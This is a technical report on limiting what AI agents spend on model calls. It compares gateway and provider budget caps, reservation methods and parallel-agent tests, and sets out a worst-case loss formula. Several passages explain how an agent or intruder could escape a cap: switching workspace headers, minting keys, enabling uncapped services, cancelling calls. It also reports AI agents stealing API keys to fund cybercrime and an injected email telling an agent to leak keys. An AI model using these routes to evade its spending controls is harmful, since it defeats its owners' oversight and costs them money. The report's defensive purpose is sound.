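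AgentCore can also limit what an agent buys. A company can write a rule that adds up an agent's purchases during a session and refuses the next one when the total reaches a budget, even if each purchase is small. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a separate payment service that limits payments to outside sellers. Both controls apply only to purchases, so neither would stop an agent from spending $5,000 on model calls.

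AWS announced dollar budgets for model use at its annual conference on 1 December 2026. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that the new Amazon Bedrock Gateway can give each user, group or application a budget, and that companies can choose between an alert and an automatic stop. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the gateway checks the budget before a request reaches the model. An application can be an agent, so the company should be able to give the email agent its own $200 budget without a separate account.

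Demand for such budgets came partly from companies whose staff had overspent. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped what its users could spend, according to ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026). Neither news report states what period the new budgets cover, how long they take to come into effect or how service resumes, so it is too early to compare them with the caps in the table.

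### Microsoft

Microsoft's spending controls depend heavily on the product. Foundry is its platform for building agents and running models, including OpenAI's. Microsoft's guide to Foundry costs covers estimates, tracking and alerts. Foundry also shows customers an estimated cost for each agent, which would help the company find which of its four agents was looping.

A customer may have to build their own spending cutoff. In a post updated in March, Microsoft (2026) describes how to do this for Azure OpenAI, its hosted version of OpenAI's models. The customer sets a budget and connects it to automated scripts that shut off the service and can later turn it back on. This suggests that Azure OpenAI had no simple equivalent of OpenAI's hard limit at the time. The customer also has to maintain the scripts and check that they work.

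Microsoft has since put budget caps in Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents. In its marketing, Microsoft claims the product is a single place to control the costs of its own agents and those of other companies, which would suit a business whose agents run on several platforms.

Microsoft offers spending limits for the paid services around Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Topedia's *New Cost Management policies for Microsoft 365 Copilot finally offer spending limits* describes monthly policies for an organisation or a group of users, and planned limits for individual users. People who reach the limit lose access until the first of the next month. The administrator sets the limit in credits instead of dollars, and the limit does not cover an agent that calls a model through Azure with its own key.

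### Caps for a single agent or session

Caps on a single agent or task are mostly a feature of gateways, though some providers, such as the speech provider Speechify, let customers cap each key directly. A gateway is more flexible because the company running it can decide how to label its traffic and which labels get a budget.

LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, can cap calls and spending in an individual session, meaning the group of calls an agent makes for one task. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* gives the example of an agent limited to 25 calls and $5 per session. The limits apply to the agent whichever of its keys it uses. When a session goes over either limit, LiteLLM blocks further calls.

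A $5 budget stops a loop early. With a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more at each step, the email agent uses about 14 cents' worth of input to handle a complaint in five calls. If it gets stuck and makes a call every ten seconds, it passes $5 on the 46th call, less than eight minutes into the loop. The limit of 25 calls would stop it sooner, at a cost of $1.70.

A session cap doesn't limit the number of sessions. If the agent handles 100 messages a day and treats each as a new session, a $5 cap allows up to $500 a day. A $5 cap also wouldn't have stopped the most expensive attack that Zhang and colleagues measured, which cost $3.40. The owner could choose a lower session cap, perhaps $1, but would still need a daily or monthly cap for the whole agent.

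LiteLLM's session counters also expire, by default after one hour. A stuck agent that keeps the same session open could then spend another $5. If that happened every hour, the loop would cost about $120 a day. Administrators can set a longer expiry time, which makes sense for agents that work on a single task for hours.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a gateway with more flexible budgets. In Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, each rule sets a dollar amount for a period and can apply to a model, a provider or any label the customer attaches to requests. One rule can give every agent a separate budget if the customer labels each request with the agent's name. A company with four agents could use one such rule to allow each agent $200, and another rule to cap their combined spending at $700. Cloudflare allows 20 rules per gateway, but one per-agent rule covers any number of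 agents.

The customer also chooses the period, and a shorter one can greatly reduce losses. With a budget of $10 a day, a loop that begins overnight costs about $10 by the next morning, while a monthly cap could let it spend $200. Normal work costs $5 a day, so the daily budget still leaves room for a busy day. But it resets every day, so an agent that nobody repairs can spend $300 over a 30-day month.

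Cloudflare's periods can be fixed or rolling. With a fixed day that ends at midnight, a looping agent might spend $10 just before midnight and another $10 just after. A rolling day always covers the previous 24 hours, so the earlier $10 would still count.

When spending reaches the limit, Cloudflare normally refuses requests until the period resets, though it warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the budget. Customers can instead have the gateway switch to a cheaper model. This keeps a useful agent working, but it also lets a runaway loop continue. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much, the loop keeps spending at a tenth of the original rate, and the customer needs another budget to stop it.

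Both gateways decide whose budget to charge using a name in the request, which identifies the session in LiteLLM and the agent in Cloudflare. An agent controlled by an attacker might be able to get a new budget by sending a different name. Cloudflare avoids this for people who sign in through its login service, because the gateway then adds the user's identity itself.

Gateways' spending limits also have gaps. Cloudflare's work only for models whose prices it knows, and it describes its cost figures as estimates. The customer who tested the $1 project at OpenAI considered using LiteLLM instead, but had found no gateway that supported every OpenAI service the company needed. The missing services included live voice connections and fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a customer's own data. The company would have had to use those directly through OpenAI, outside any gateway's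 budget.

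## How a cap is enforced and how far spending can pass it

The exact cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes, so it isn't known until the model has finished answering. A system that enforces a cap can either add up costs afterwards, which lets some calls go over the cap, or set aside an estimated amount before each call. How far the email agent can spend past $200 depends on which method the system uses and how quickly it records the agent's spending.

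### One request through a gateway

The Claude apps gateway, which companies run for their own developers, adds up the cost of calls after they run. Suppose a developer runs the email agent through it with a $200 monthly cap, and the agent gets stuck in the loop described earlier, adding 1,000 tokens to its prompt with every call. After 311 calls, it has spent $199.04 on input.

The agent now sends call 312. According to Anthropic, the gateway makes a single database query to find the developer's caps and their spending in the current day, week and month. A cap set for that developer takes priority. Without one, the gateway uses the strictest cap among the developer's groups, or the organisation's default if the groups have no cap. If none of these exists, the developer can spend without limit.

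Since $199.04 is below $200, the gateway forwards the call. When the answer is complete, a meter calculates the price from its token counts and adds it to the daily, weekly and monthly totals. This call costs $1.26, which brings the month to $200.30. The gateway then refuses call 313 with error 429. The error message includes the date the cap resets, and a separate marker indicates that the program should not retry.

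The overshoot is only 30 cents because the agent waits for each answer before it sends the next call. The meter runs separately from the delivery of answers, so a fault in it doesn't interrupt the developer's work, though it could presumably leave a call uncounted.

### Wrong prices and interrupted answers

The meter's totals are estimates, and Anthropic recommends checking them against the provider's own records. The meter prices each call at the rates the company has entered. If there are none, it uses the list price for the model name sent to the provider, or for the model the company has matched to that name. If it has no list price either, it uses default rates of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so that calls to unknown models aren't counted as free.

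That fallback price can be too high or too low. If the gateway didn't recognise Opus 5.5, which costs $4 and $20, it would overcount by a quarter and stop the email agent after $160 of real spending. If it didn't recognise a model that costs $10 and $50, it would count half the spending, and the $200 cap would allow $400. A lower fallback price allows more overspending. The sample settings in Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement*, the guide to an experimental gateway, price unknown models at $1 and $2. An agent using Opus 5.5 under an unrecognised name could spend $800 or more before that gateway counted $200.

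An agent can also disconnect before the model finishes. The gateway then misses the final token count, which the provider normally sends at the end of the answer. Anthropic's gateway instead estimates the output from the text it has already passed on, at about four characters per token. Anthropic calls this estimate a floor, and it prevents an agent from avoiding the cap by disconnecting early on every call.

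Hadrian sets aside money before each call, but returns all of it if the call fails or the agent cancels it. An agent that cancelled every call near the end could receive most of each answer without using up its budget. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents under strict controls. If that system can't determine what happened to a request after sending it, and has no better measurement, it charges the maximum amount it had set aside. This can overcharge the agent's budget, but the agent gains nothing by disconnecting.

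### When the budget check is unavailable

Anthropic's gateway waits up to two seconds for its database. If the database doesn't respond, the gateway normally fails open, meaning it forwards the request and logs a warning. An administrator can make it fail closed instead, so that it refuses requests until it can check the budget again.

Failing open keeps a database fault from stopping every developer's work, but it removes the cap for as long as the fault lasts. If a group of agents were spending $12 a minute, a one-hour outage would allow $720 of unchecked spending. For an unattended agent, failing closed is usually better, because nobody may be watching the bill and work such as answering customer email can wait an hour.

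A database can also return an outdated total. LiteLLM, the gateway program with session budgets, keeps its running totals in Redis, a data store shared by all copies of the gateway. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that Redis may reload an older copy of its data after a restart, and an agent could then spend past its cap until the gateway corrects the total. A stricter setting makes LiteLLM also check the main database and refuse the request if neither source can confirm the total.

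LiteLLM has a more serious gap when it runs without a database. The overall budget then has no effect. LiteLLM logs one warning at startup and forwards every request.

### Charging afterwards and reserving in advance

Agentgateway offers per-key budgets in dollars but, like Anthropic's gateway, deducts a request's cost only after the answer arrives. Its *Budget and spend limits* describes a budget as "a cap on what a key can start". The request that takes spending past the budget finishes, and the gateway refuses the next one. If the provider doesn't report the usage, agentgateway deducts nothing.

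If a single agent waits for each answer before sending its next call, this method lets spending pass the cap by at most the cost of one call. Parallel calls can pass it by more. Suppose ten sub-agents share the $200 budget, and each sends a $1.26 call when the recorded total is $199.04. The gateway forwards all ten because none has finished and the total hasn't changed, so spending reaches about $212.

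Reservation prevents this by setting money aside before each call. LiteLLM now does so by default, in four steps:

1. It estimates the most that the request could cost, from its contents and the model's prices.
2. It adds that amount to the spending already counted.
3. If the sum would exceed the budget, it refuses the request before the provider receives it.
4. After the answer arrives, it replaces the estimate with the actual cost.

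LiteLLM would hold at least $1.26 for each call. With $199.04 of the $200 cap spent, it would refuse all ten calls, because only 96 cents remain. With $3 left, it would allow the first two calls and refuse the third, even though neither of the first two had finished.

The system has to reserve each request's estimated cost before running it. If it only checked the estimate against the remaining budget, ten agents could all pass the same check and together exceed the budget. *Agent libOS* distinguishes a preliminary check, which can reject a request that is obviously too large, from a reservation, which also reduces the budget available to other agents.

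LiteLLM bases the estimate on the longest answer the model might give, which is the limit set in the request or, if there is none, the model's own maximum. For a model that can write 100,000 tokens at $20 per million, it would hold $2 for the output of every call. With $10 left in the budget, no more than five calls could run at once, even though a typical 200-token reply from the email agent costs 0.4 cents. If the program limited answers to 1,000 tokens, LiteLLM would hold only 2 cents for the output of each call.

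A fixed estimate is simpler but can be far too low. By default, Hadrian reserves 10 cents for each request, regardless of its contents. The looping agent's 200th call costs 82 cents. If ten sub-agents each made such a call at once with $1 left in the budget, Hadrian would admit all ten, at a total cost of $8.20. The claim in its documentation that spending stays within budget even when 100 requests arrive at once is true only if the estimate is high enough.

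Reservation doesn't work for every kind of request. LiteLLM can't estimate the cost of some image and audio requests, so it checks those against past spending. It also can't price a batch job, in which a customer submits a file of prompts to process later, because the request contains only a reference to the file. A batch of 10,000 prompts, each as long as the email agent's first one, would cost $200 at the normal input price. LiteLLM would accept the batch even with only $1 left in the budget and record the cost when the batch finished.

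LiteLLM also sometimes fails to release a reservation after the request has ended. The reserved amount still counts against the budget, so LiteLLM rejects requests that the budget could cover. Administrators can turn reservation off as a temporary remedy, but parallel requests can then exceed the budget again.

### Khan's tests of parallel agents

Khan, who compiled the catalogue of overspending incidents, also tested what happens when parallel agents share a budget. In each run, three agents shared a budget of 0.06 cents and each made a call that cost 0.023 cents, so the budget was enough for only two of the three calls.

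In the faulty version, each agent checked the shared counter, called the model, and recorded the cost when the answer came back. All three checked the counter before any of them had recorded a cost, so they spent 0.069 cents, 15% over the cap, in each of the 30 runs.

Khan compared this with three disciplined designs. Two used a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the counter and reserve money. Khan wrote one of these in Python and the other in Rust, a programming language with strict rules about how programs share data. The third, also in Rust, split the budget into three parts before the agents started, and Khan ran it with two caps.

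| Design | Cap | Calls admitted | Average spending | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 0.06 cents | 3 of 3 | 0.069 cents | 30 of 30 |
| Locked counter with reservation, Python | 0.06 cents | 1 of 3 | 0.023 cents | 0 of 30 |
| Locked counter with reservation, Rust | 0.06 cents | 1 of 3 | 0.001 cents | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget | 0.06 cents | 0 of 3 | 0 cents | 0 of 30 |
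| Divided budget | 0.10 cents | 3 of 3 | 0.069 cents | 0 of 30 |

The disciplined designs never overspent, but with the smaller cap they blocked useful work. The locked counters reserved 0.031 cents for each call. Two reservations came to 0.062 cents, just over the cap, so only one agent could proceed even though the actual cost of two calls would have fitted. Dividing the budget gave each agent 0.02 cents, less than the estimate for a single call, so none could start. The locked Rust counter spent so little only because Khan tested it with a much shorter prompt.

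These results show how the failure works, but not how often it happens. Khan set the models to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated 30 times. The faulty version also overspends only when the three calls together cost more than the cap. Khan varied the randomness of the answers in 160 other runs, which provide better evidence that reservation works. In those runs, the reservation system never exceeded its cap and never wrongly refused a call.

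Khan also ran a single agent in a retry loop with a cap of 2 cents. Five existing controls let the agent overspend in every run, including LiteLLM in a mode that charged budgets after each call. LiteLLM now reserves budget before each call by default, and this result doesn't cover that mode. Some of the other controls limited only the number of steps. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap.

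Khan's Rust program stayed within the 2-cent limit, but so did a four-line Python counter in a comparable test with a single agent. Reserving the budget correctly matters more than the programming language. Rust's advantage in Khan's design is that the compiler rejects a program in which two agents use the same piece of the budget, so the programmer finds the mistake before running it.

Microsoft found a similar fault in TokenOps, its system for controlling what an agent spends on one task. A research agent and a summarising agent were supposed to share a $2 budget. They ran as separate processes, each with its own counter starting at zero, so together they could spend $4. The system had passed every test despite this fault. Microsoft fixed it by keeping one shared record of spending that both agents read and update.

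### The price of reservation

A reservation has to cover the most expensive answer the model might give, so it usually holds more than the call costs. Khan's default method held about 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times but the median was 2.51, so a minority of very high estimates raised the average.

The gateway returns the unused part of the hold after each call, so the customer's bill doesn't rise. But other agents can't use the held money in the meantime, and the gateway starts refusing calls before the budget has run out. Khan tried this with a 5-cent cap on 40 small tasks, using Rig, a framework for building agents in Rust. The system completed 22 tasks, refused 18, and spent 4.04 cents. The average task cost about 0.18 cents, but the system held 5.64 times the actual cost, or roughly a cent per task, so it began refusing tasks when about a cent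 remained.

The waste matters less with a larger budget. If the gateway had to reserve six times the $1.26 cost of the looping email agent's call, it would start refusing calls with about $7.60 left, after the agent had spent about $192 of its $200.

Better estimates reduce the waste. Adjusting the estimates based on earlier calls lowered the median estimate to 2.11 times the actual cost. Having the provider count the prompt's tokens first brought the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. That delay would be easily acceptable for the email agent, at ten seconds a call, but not for a live voice assistant.

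### Hidden reasoning and missing usage reports

A reservation based on the limit for the visible answer can be much too small for a reasoning model. The customer also pays for the model's hidden reasoning, which Khan estimates can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible answer.

Suppose the email agent limits its answers to 1,000 tokens, and the gateway reserves 2 cents for output at the Opus 5.5 price. If the model also wrote 50,000 tokens of hidden reasoning outside that limit, the output would cost $1.02. Twenty such calls at once could exceed the budget by $20, even though the gateway reserved money for each one. Reserving enough for the worst case solves this but ties up a lot of money. Khan measured reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost for models with extended reasoning.

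Khan recommends controlling the cost of a call mainly through provider settings that limit how much a model reasons. The gateway can then reserve enough money for the permitted reasoning and the answer. If the settings influence the amount of reasoning without fixing a maximum, the cost estimate remains uncertain.

Any counter outside the provider also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan cites four bug reports of missing or incorrect usage figures in Pydantic AI, an agent framework. Khan also simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half the real usage. Spending exceeded the cap in 666 of them, by an average of 13.9%. When the provider reported only a fifth of the real usage, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%.

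Checking the bill after every three calls reduced that average to about 23% in a similar simulation. Few companies could do this, because bills often take longer to appear than three calls take to run. Comparing the counter with the bill every day would at least show whether the counter was consistently too low.

### Calls in progress and late data

Refusing new calls doesn't end those already running. Google Cloud, for example, lets them finish and charges for them. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which proposes formal spending limits for agents, notes that stopping a call partway would need the model provider's support.

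Long jobs can push spending well past a cap. Google's *Billing* warns that batch jobs and agent sessions may exceed a project's cap in the Gemini API. Even a prepaid balance can fall below zero, because Google may take some time to cut off usage after the credit runs out. Google then deducts the debt from the customer's next purchase.

The enforcement delay is usually a bigger problem for caps that depend on billing data. If the email agent's loop reached a $200 AI Studio cap and continued at six calls a minute, it would make 60 more calls during the ten-minute delay and spend another $83.

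Some delays could be much longer, because Google Cloud has fast cost estimates for only some services. Caps on the rest depend on ordinary cost data, which usually arrives within a day but sometimes takes longer. Google Cloud doesn't state which eligible services are in each group, so a customer can't assume that every cap responds within minutes.

### The worst case for one budget

These delays and running calls put an upper limit on what a failure can cost. The calculation needs five quantities:

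- B is the cap.
- r is the burn rate, in dollars per minute, that the rate limits allow for new requests.
- d is the enforcement delay in minutes.
- c is the largest number of requests that can be in progress at once.
- m is the highest possible cost of one request.

Consider the moment just before the cost of finished requests passes the cap. Those requests have cost less than B. Up to c others are still in progress, including the one that will cross the line, and they can add at most c·m. During the next d minutes, before the first refusal, the agents can also start new requests costing at most r·d. For one budget scope in one period,

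loss ≤ B + r·d + c·m

Suppose the $200 cap has a ten-minute delay, the rate limits allow $12 of spending a minute, and 20 requests can run at once, each costing at most $1. At Opus 5.5 prices, $1 pays for a prompt of 200,000 tokens and an answer of 10,000. The loss can then reach $200 + $12 × 10 + 20 × $1 = $340, or 70% more than the cap.

| Situation | Calculation | Highest loss | Above the cap |
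|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $200 + $120 + $20 | $340 | 70% |
| Cap of $5,000 | $5,000 + $120 + $20 | $5,140 | 2.8% |
| Burn rate cut to $1.20 a minute | $200 + $12 + $20 | $232 | 16% |
| Almost no delay | $200 + $0 + $20 | $220 | 10% |
| Data a full day late | $200 + $17,280 + $20 | $17,500 | 8,650% |

Spending can pass either the $200 or the $5,000 cap by up to $140, because the overshoot doesn't depend on the size of the cap. The overshoot is therefore proportionally larger for small caps. A developer who sets a $5 cap on an experiment with the same limits and delay could lose $145.

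Customers usually can't shorten a provider's delay, but they can often lower the rate limits. Cutting the spending rate to a tenth has the same effect as cutting the delay to a tenth. It would also barely affect the email agent's normal work, since the agent usually spends $5 in a whole day and could spend that in just over four minutes at $1.20 a minute.

Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they are willing to spend, and the formula gives the margin. With the starting values, the company would need a cap of $60 to keep its losses under $200, and the email agent would use that up in 12 days of ordinary work. With the lower burn rate, a cap of $168 would be enough, which covers the agent's normal $150 a month.

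Reservation removes most of the overshoot because the gateway counts each request's estimated cost before sending it. If every estimate is high enough and all agents share one up-to-date total, the loss can't exceed B. Hidden reasoning or wrong prices can make the estimates too low, in which case the loss can exceed B.

The burn rate in the formula has to reflect the most expensive model and tools the key can use, because rate limits usually count tokens or requests, not dollars. Many rate limits allow short bursts, so the r·d term can be too low when the delay is only a few seconds. The formula holds only if the system counts costs correctly and nobody raises the cap. It covers a single budget, so a company with several has to add up the results for each.

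Without a rate limit, the spending rate r can be very large. At the accounting agent's $833 a minute, a $200 cap with a ten-minute delay would have allowed more than $8,500 of spending.

### Failures that continue past a reset

An agent that keeps malfunctioning past a reset can spend the cap twice. Anthropic's gateway resets monthly caps at midnight UTC on the first of the month, which in summer is 8 p.m. the previous evening in New York. Suppose the email agent has spent nothing that month and starts looping at 7 p.m. that evening. It reaches $200 by 7:52, and the gateway starts refusing its calls. If the program ignores the instruction not to retry, its calls succeed again at 8 p.m. The prompt is already long, so the agent spends the second $200 in only 22 minutes. With the starting values from the table, the highest loss over the two months would be $680.

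A runaway loop restarts automatically when the budget resets, unless the owner has made the agent stop completely after a budget refusal and wait for a person to restart it.

Budget periods don't always match calendar months. In agentgateway, a 30-day budget runs in consecutive 30-day periods regardless of when months begin. One calendar month can include parts of two periods, so a $200 budget might produce $400 of charges on a single monthly bill even when enforcement works correctly. At Google, moving a project to another billing account keeps the AI Studio cap but resets the counted spending to zero, so the project can use its full budget again in the same month.

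### A €1,006.55 bill on a €600 limit

A Gemini customer named David reported in *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* that spending on a project reached €1,006.55, 68% over the €600 monthly limit he had set. A few calls in progress would not explain an overshoot that large. David asked Google to investigate and refund the excess.

The project's spending jumped by €409.29 on 30 and 31 May 2026. Without the jump, it would have spent €597.26, just under its limit, so almost all of the jump was over the cap.

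A ten-minute delay alone could explain the overshoot only if the project spent about €41 a minute. A thief sending many requests at once could spend that fast, and the post's title suggests that someone took the key from code the website sent to its visitors. However, David didn't give the times of the charges. Long-running jobs, a longer delay than usual or a fault in Google's enforcement could also have caused the overshoot.

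The post is one customer's unverified account, but it is a useful warning because an overshoot of this size is within the formula's range for a modest cap with a ten-minute delay. David also mentioned three similar complaints, with losses of $2,200 to about $6,000, but didn't show that they had the same cause.

### Can a budget cap stop a runaway agent?

In its post about TokenOps, Microsoft describes the usual control as a monthly cap on a key or team. It argues that such a cap can't stop the run that overspends, because the total is known only after that run has finished.

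The objection is sound for caps that rely on late billing data. The accounting agent made all its calls in less than an hour, so a cap based on day-old figures would not have stopped it before the money was spent. Even a ten-minute delay is too long for an agent that can spend hundreds of dollars a minute.

A gateway with a live counter can stop a loop while it is still running. The email agent's loop takes 52 minutes to spend $200, and a gateway that updates its total after every answer refuses the next call once the total reaches the cap. A gateway that also reserves budget before each call can refuse the call that would exceed the cap. Microsoft's product comparison lists LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare as able to stop requests before they reach the provider. TokenOps also has a budget cap that halts a run when its spending reaches a set amount.

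Microsoft makes a more convincing case for giving each run its own budget, as LiteLLM's session budgets do, because this stops a loop far sooner than a monthly cap. Microsoft adds that one run may use several keys, providers and programs, while a gateway usually counts spending by key or team and can't tell which calls belong to the same run. Session budgets solve this only for calls that pass through LiteLLM with the right session name.

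TokenOps counts every call towards its run. Before each call, it can check whether the most expensive possible answer would fit the remaining budget. If not, it lowers the limit on the answer's length or halts the run. In 27 trials, Microsoft found that TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. The share of runs that finished within budget rose from 67% to 96%.

Those trials compared TokenOps with no spending control, so they don't show that it works better than a gateway with a live cap. By default in TokenOps, each process checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared record just after the call, because checking the shared record every time would slow the agent down. Two agents working at once could therefore exceed their budget slightly, unless the company turns on the stricter check.

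## Giving each agent its own credentials and budget

A spend cap confines a failure to one agent only if that agent has its own budget. Suppose a company runs 20 agents, each normally costing $20 a month, and wants to spend no more than $1,000 a month in total. For simplicity, assume that every cap stops spending at exactly the set amount.

If 20 agents share one $1,000 monthly cap and one starts looping on the first of the month, it can spend the whole $1,000. The provider then refuses requests from the other 19. If each agent has its own $50 cap, the loop costs $50 and stops only that agent.

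Separate caps are much less useful when all the agents fail together. If the company installs a faulty update on all 20, each can spend its $50, and the total is $1,000 again. The company therefore also needs a cap for the whole organisation. Normal spending is $400 a month, so it could set that cap at $600.

| Caps | One agent fails | All 20 agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| One shared cap of $1,000 | Costs up to $1,000 and stops all 20 | Costs $1,000 and stops all 20 |
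| $50 for each agent | Costs $50 and stops one | Costs $1,000 and stops all 20 |
| $50 for each agent and $600 for the organisation | Costs $50 and stops one | Costs $600 and stops all 20 |

With both kinds of cap, one failing agent would bring the month's total to $430, well below the organisation's $600 cap. Seven agents would have to fail in the same month before that cap stopped the healthy ones.

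The organisation's cap also covers agents that nobody has budgeted for. If a developer starts a 21st agent and forgets to give it a limit, the company still can't lose more than $600.

Separate budgets make a busy month harder to handle. An agent that needs $60 stops at $50, even if the other 19 have $570 of unused budget. The company could raise each agent's cap to $80. The 20 caps would then add up to $1,600, but the organisation's cap would still limit total spending to $600. However, one failure could then cost up to $80 instead of $50.

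### Twenty keys can share one budget

Keys in the same OpenAI project or Anthropic workspace usually share its cap, even if each agent has its own key. A company with 20 agents therefore needs 20 projects or workspaces to cap each agent's spending separately.

Capping 20 agents separately also requires 20 projects at Google, because Google Cloud doesn't allow two budgets with the same scope. Each cap covers one service, so 20 agents that each use both the Gemini API and Cloud Run need 40 caps. A script can create them through Google's budget API. A company that buys Google Cloud through a reseller can't use these caps and would need a gateway or the separate cap in AI Studio.

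Sub-agents should normally share the budget of the agent that started them. If each new sub-agent came with its own $50, a looping agent could increase its budget by starting more of them.

### Rights that would let an agent escape its cap

A $50 cap doesn't limit an agent that can raise the cap or move its work to a project without one. Each provider has its own permissions for changing caps, and the agent should have none of them.

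| System | What allows someone to change a cap |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Permission to manage the settings of the organisation or project; an admin key can also delete the organisation's limit |
| Google Cloud | `billing.budgets.configureSpendCap` on the billing account, or `billing.resourcebudgets.configureSpendCap` on the project, together with the permissions to view and edit budgets |
| Anthropic | The Workspace Admin role, which gives full control over a workspace's settings; organisation admins have it in every workspace |
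| Anthropic's gateway for company developers | A key with write access to the gateway's admin functions, or membership of an administrators' group |

Google's project-level permission, which is easy to overlook, lets a person or program manage the project's budget without any rights on the billing account. An engineer who gives an agent broad control over its own project could therefore also let it lift its cap. The agent also should not be able to move the project to another billing account, since that deletes the caps.

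Some agents have a reason to look at spending, such as writing a weekly cost report. Anthropic's gateway has read-only admin keys for this purpose. It also records every change to a cap, including the old and new amounts and the credential used to make it.

A less obvious risk is that a hijacked agent could create a second key, which may still work after the owner revokes the original. A second key in the same workspace doesn't increase the budget, but it could let the agent keep spending what remains. According to Anthropic, every workspace role that can use the API can also create and manage keys. An agent should therefore have only a key, without access to a browser or account where someone is logged in with one of those roles.

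Permission to create projects or switch on services is more dangerous. A new project normally has no cap of its own. An agent with a $50 cap on the Gemini API that can switch on services could turn on Google's Agent Platform in the same project and use models there that the cap doesn't cover.

Criminals already use these rights. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes intruders running AI models at a victim's expense. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's account of a group that obtained AI keys, tried to create more and to enable related services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another intruder kept creating and deleting service accounts (accounts for programs) to get around rate limits. A cap on the project would still have counted the spending from all of those accounts.

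Help Net Security reports that in several incidents, intruders turned on AI services that the victims had switched off. One intruder disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for optimising bills. Another used a flaw in LiteLLM, the gateway program, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. A gateway's cap gives little protection against someone who can do that, so the provider's own cap is a useful second barrier.

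Raising a quota can have the same effect as raising a cap. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* summarises a case from an earlier Google report, in which an intruder created a service account with editing rights and copied its keys out of the victim's system. The intruder then asked Google for a higher GPU quota and ran several large machines at the victim's expense.

### Anthropic keys that can choose a workspace

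Some Anthropic keys aren't tied to a specific workspace, so a program using one includes a workspace ID in a header of each request. The user or service account that owns the key must have access to that workspace.

Suppose the company gives an agent such a key, owned by a service account that can use all 20 workspaces. After the agent spends $50 in its own workspace, Anthropic starts refusing its requests. But if the agent, or an attacker controlling it, changes the workspace ID in the header, it can spend another $50 in the next workspace. If it starts doing this on the first of the month, it can spend $600 across 12 workspaces before the organisation's cap stops all 20 agents. Without that cap, it could spend $1,000, as much as under one shared cap.

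Anthropic also lets users manage workspaces and members with keys that have no fixed workspace, presumably as far as the key owner's role permits. With enough rights, an agent could use such a key to list the existing workspaces or create a new one without a cap. An organisation admin's personal key is a particularly bad choice because admins automatically have access to every workspace.

It is safer to use a single-workspace key that belongs to a service account with access to that workspace only. The company can check the key's record to see which workspace it is bound to. Anthropic's responses also include the ID of the workspace that handled the request, so a test call will reveal a mistake.

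### Keeping the key out of the agent's reach

An agent can't leak a key it has never received. A credential-adding proxy is a server that holds the provider's key and attaches it to the agent's requests. The gateways described earlier can do this job. A call goes through five steps:

1. The agent sends its prompt to the proxy with a credential that works only there.
2. The proxy uses that credential to identify the agent.
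3. It checks that the agent may use the requested model and has money left in its budget.
4. It replaces the agent's credential with the provider's key and forwards the request.
5. It records the cost and returns the model's answer without the key.

If a customer's email tells the agent to send its keys to a stranger, the agent has only the proxy credential to send. If the proxy accepts connections only from the company's network, a stranger outside that network can't use the credential.

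The agent can still spend money. If injected instructions make it research a thousand companies, it sends ordinary requests with a valid proxy credential, and the proxy adds the API key to each one. The proxy therefore needs a $50 budget for each agent, tied to the agent's credential rather than to a name in the request.

Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, lost money through a badly protected proxy in April 2026. He had published an app from AI Studio months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. An attacker found the app's public address and sent more than 60,000 requests. Google's proxy added the API key to each request, and Davies received a bill for A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400).

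Davies had used a separate key for each project, separate billing accounts and two-factor authentication. None of these stopped the attacker, who didn't need to steal the key or log in because the app accepted requests from anyone who knew its address. Davies's A$10 budget only sent an alert, which he saw the next morning. Google automatically raised its own spending limit for the account during the attack, so that limit was little help either.

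A hard cap of A$10 on the project would have stopped the attack the same night, though some charges would still have built up during the enforcement delay. Google had introduced such caps in AI Studio the month before. Davies was fortunate that Google apparently waived the bill and his bank returned the payments that had gone through.

A proxy also keeps many keys in one place, where thieves can look for them. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports Amazon's account of a campaign that began on 3 October 2026. AI agents searched the internet for exposed AI apps and gateways, including LiteLLM. They took the keys they found, tested them and used the working ones to pay for further searches. The agents' records named hundreds of targets, although Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them.

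If the company's proxy uses one provider key for all 20 agents, a thief who steals that key can spend the organisation's whole $600. Keeping 20 keys in the proxy, one for each capped project, doesn't help if the thief takes them all. But if only one key leaks, for instance through a log file, the loss is $50. The company can also replace that key without interrupting the other agents.

### Public keys that gained access to Gemini

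An owner can restrict a key to the models or services the agent needs. Limiting the key to a cheaper model slows a runaway loop's spending, and limiting it to one service stops the agent from spending on others.

For years, Google told developers that they could put certain keys in the public code of their websites, for example to display a Google map. These keys identified the project for billing and were not supposed to be secret. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that if anyone later enabled the Gemini API in the same project, an unrestricted key could be used for Gemini as well, and Google sent no warning.

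New keys were unrestricted by default, so they worked with every service enabled in the project. A visitor to a web page containing one of these keys could copy it from the source code, run Gemini at the owner's expense and read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini.

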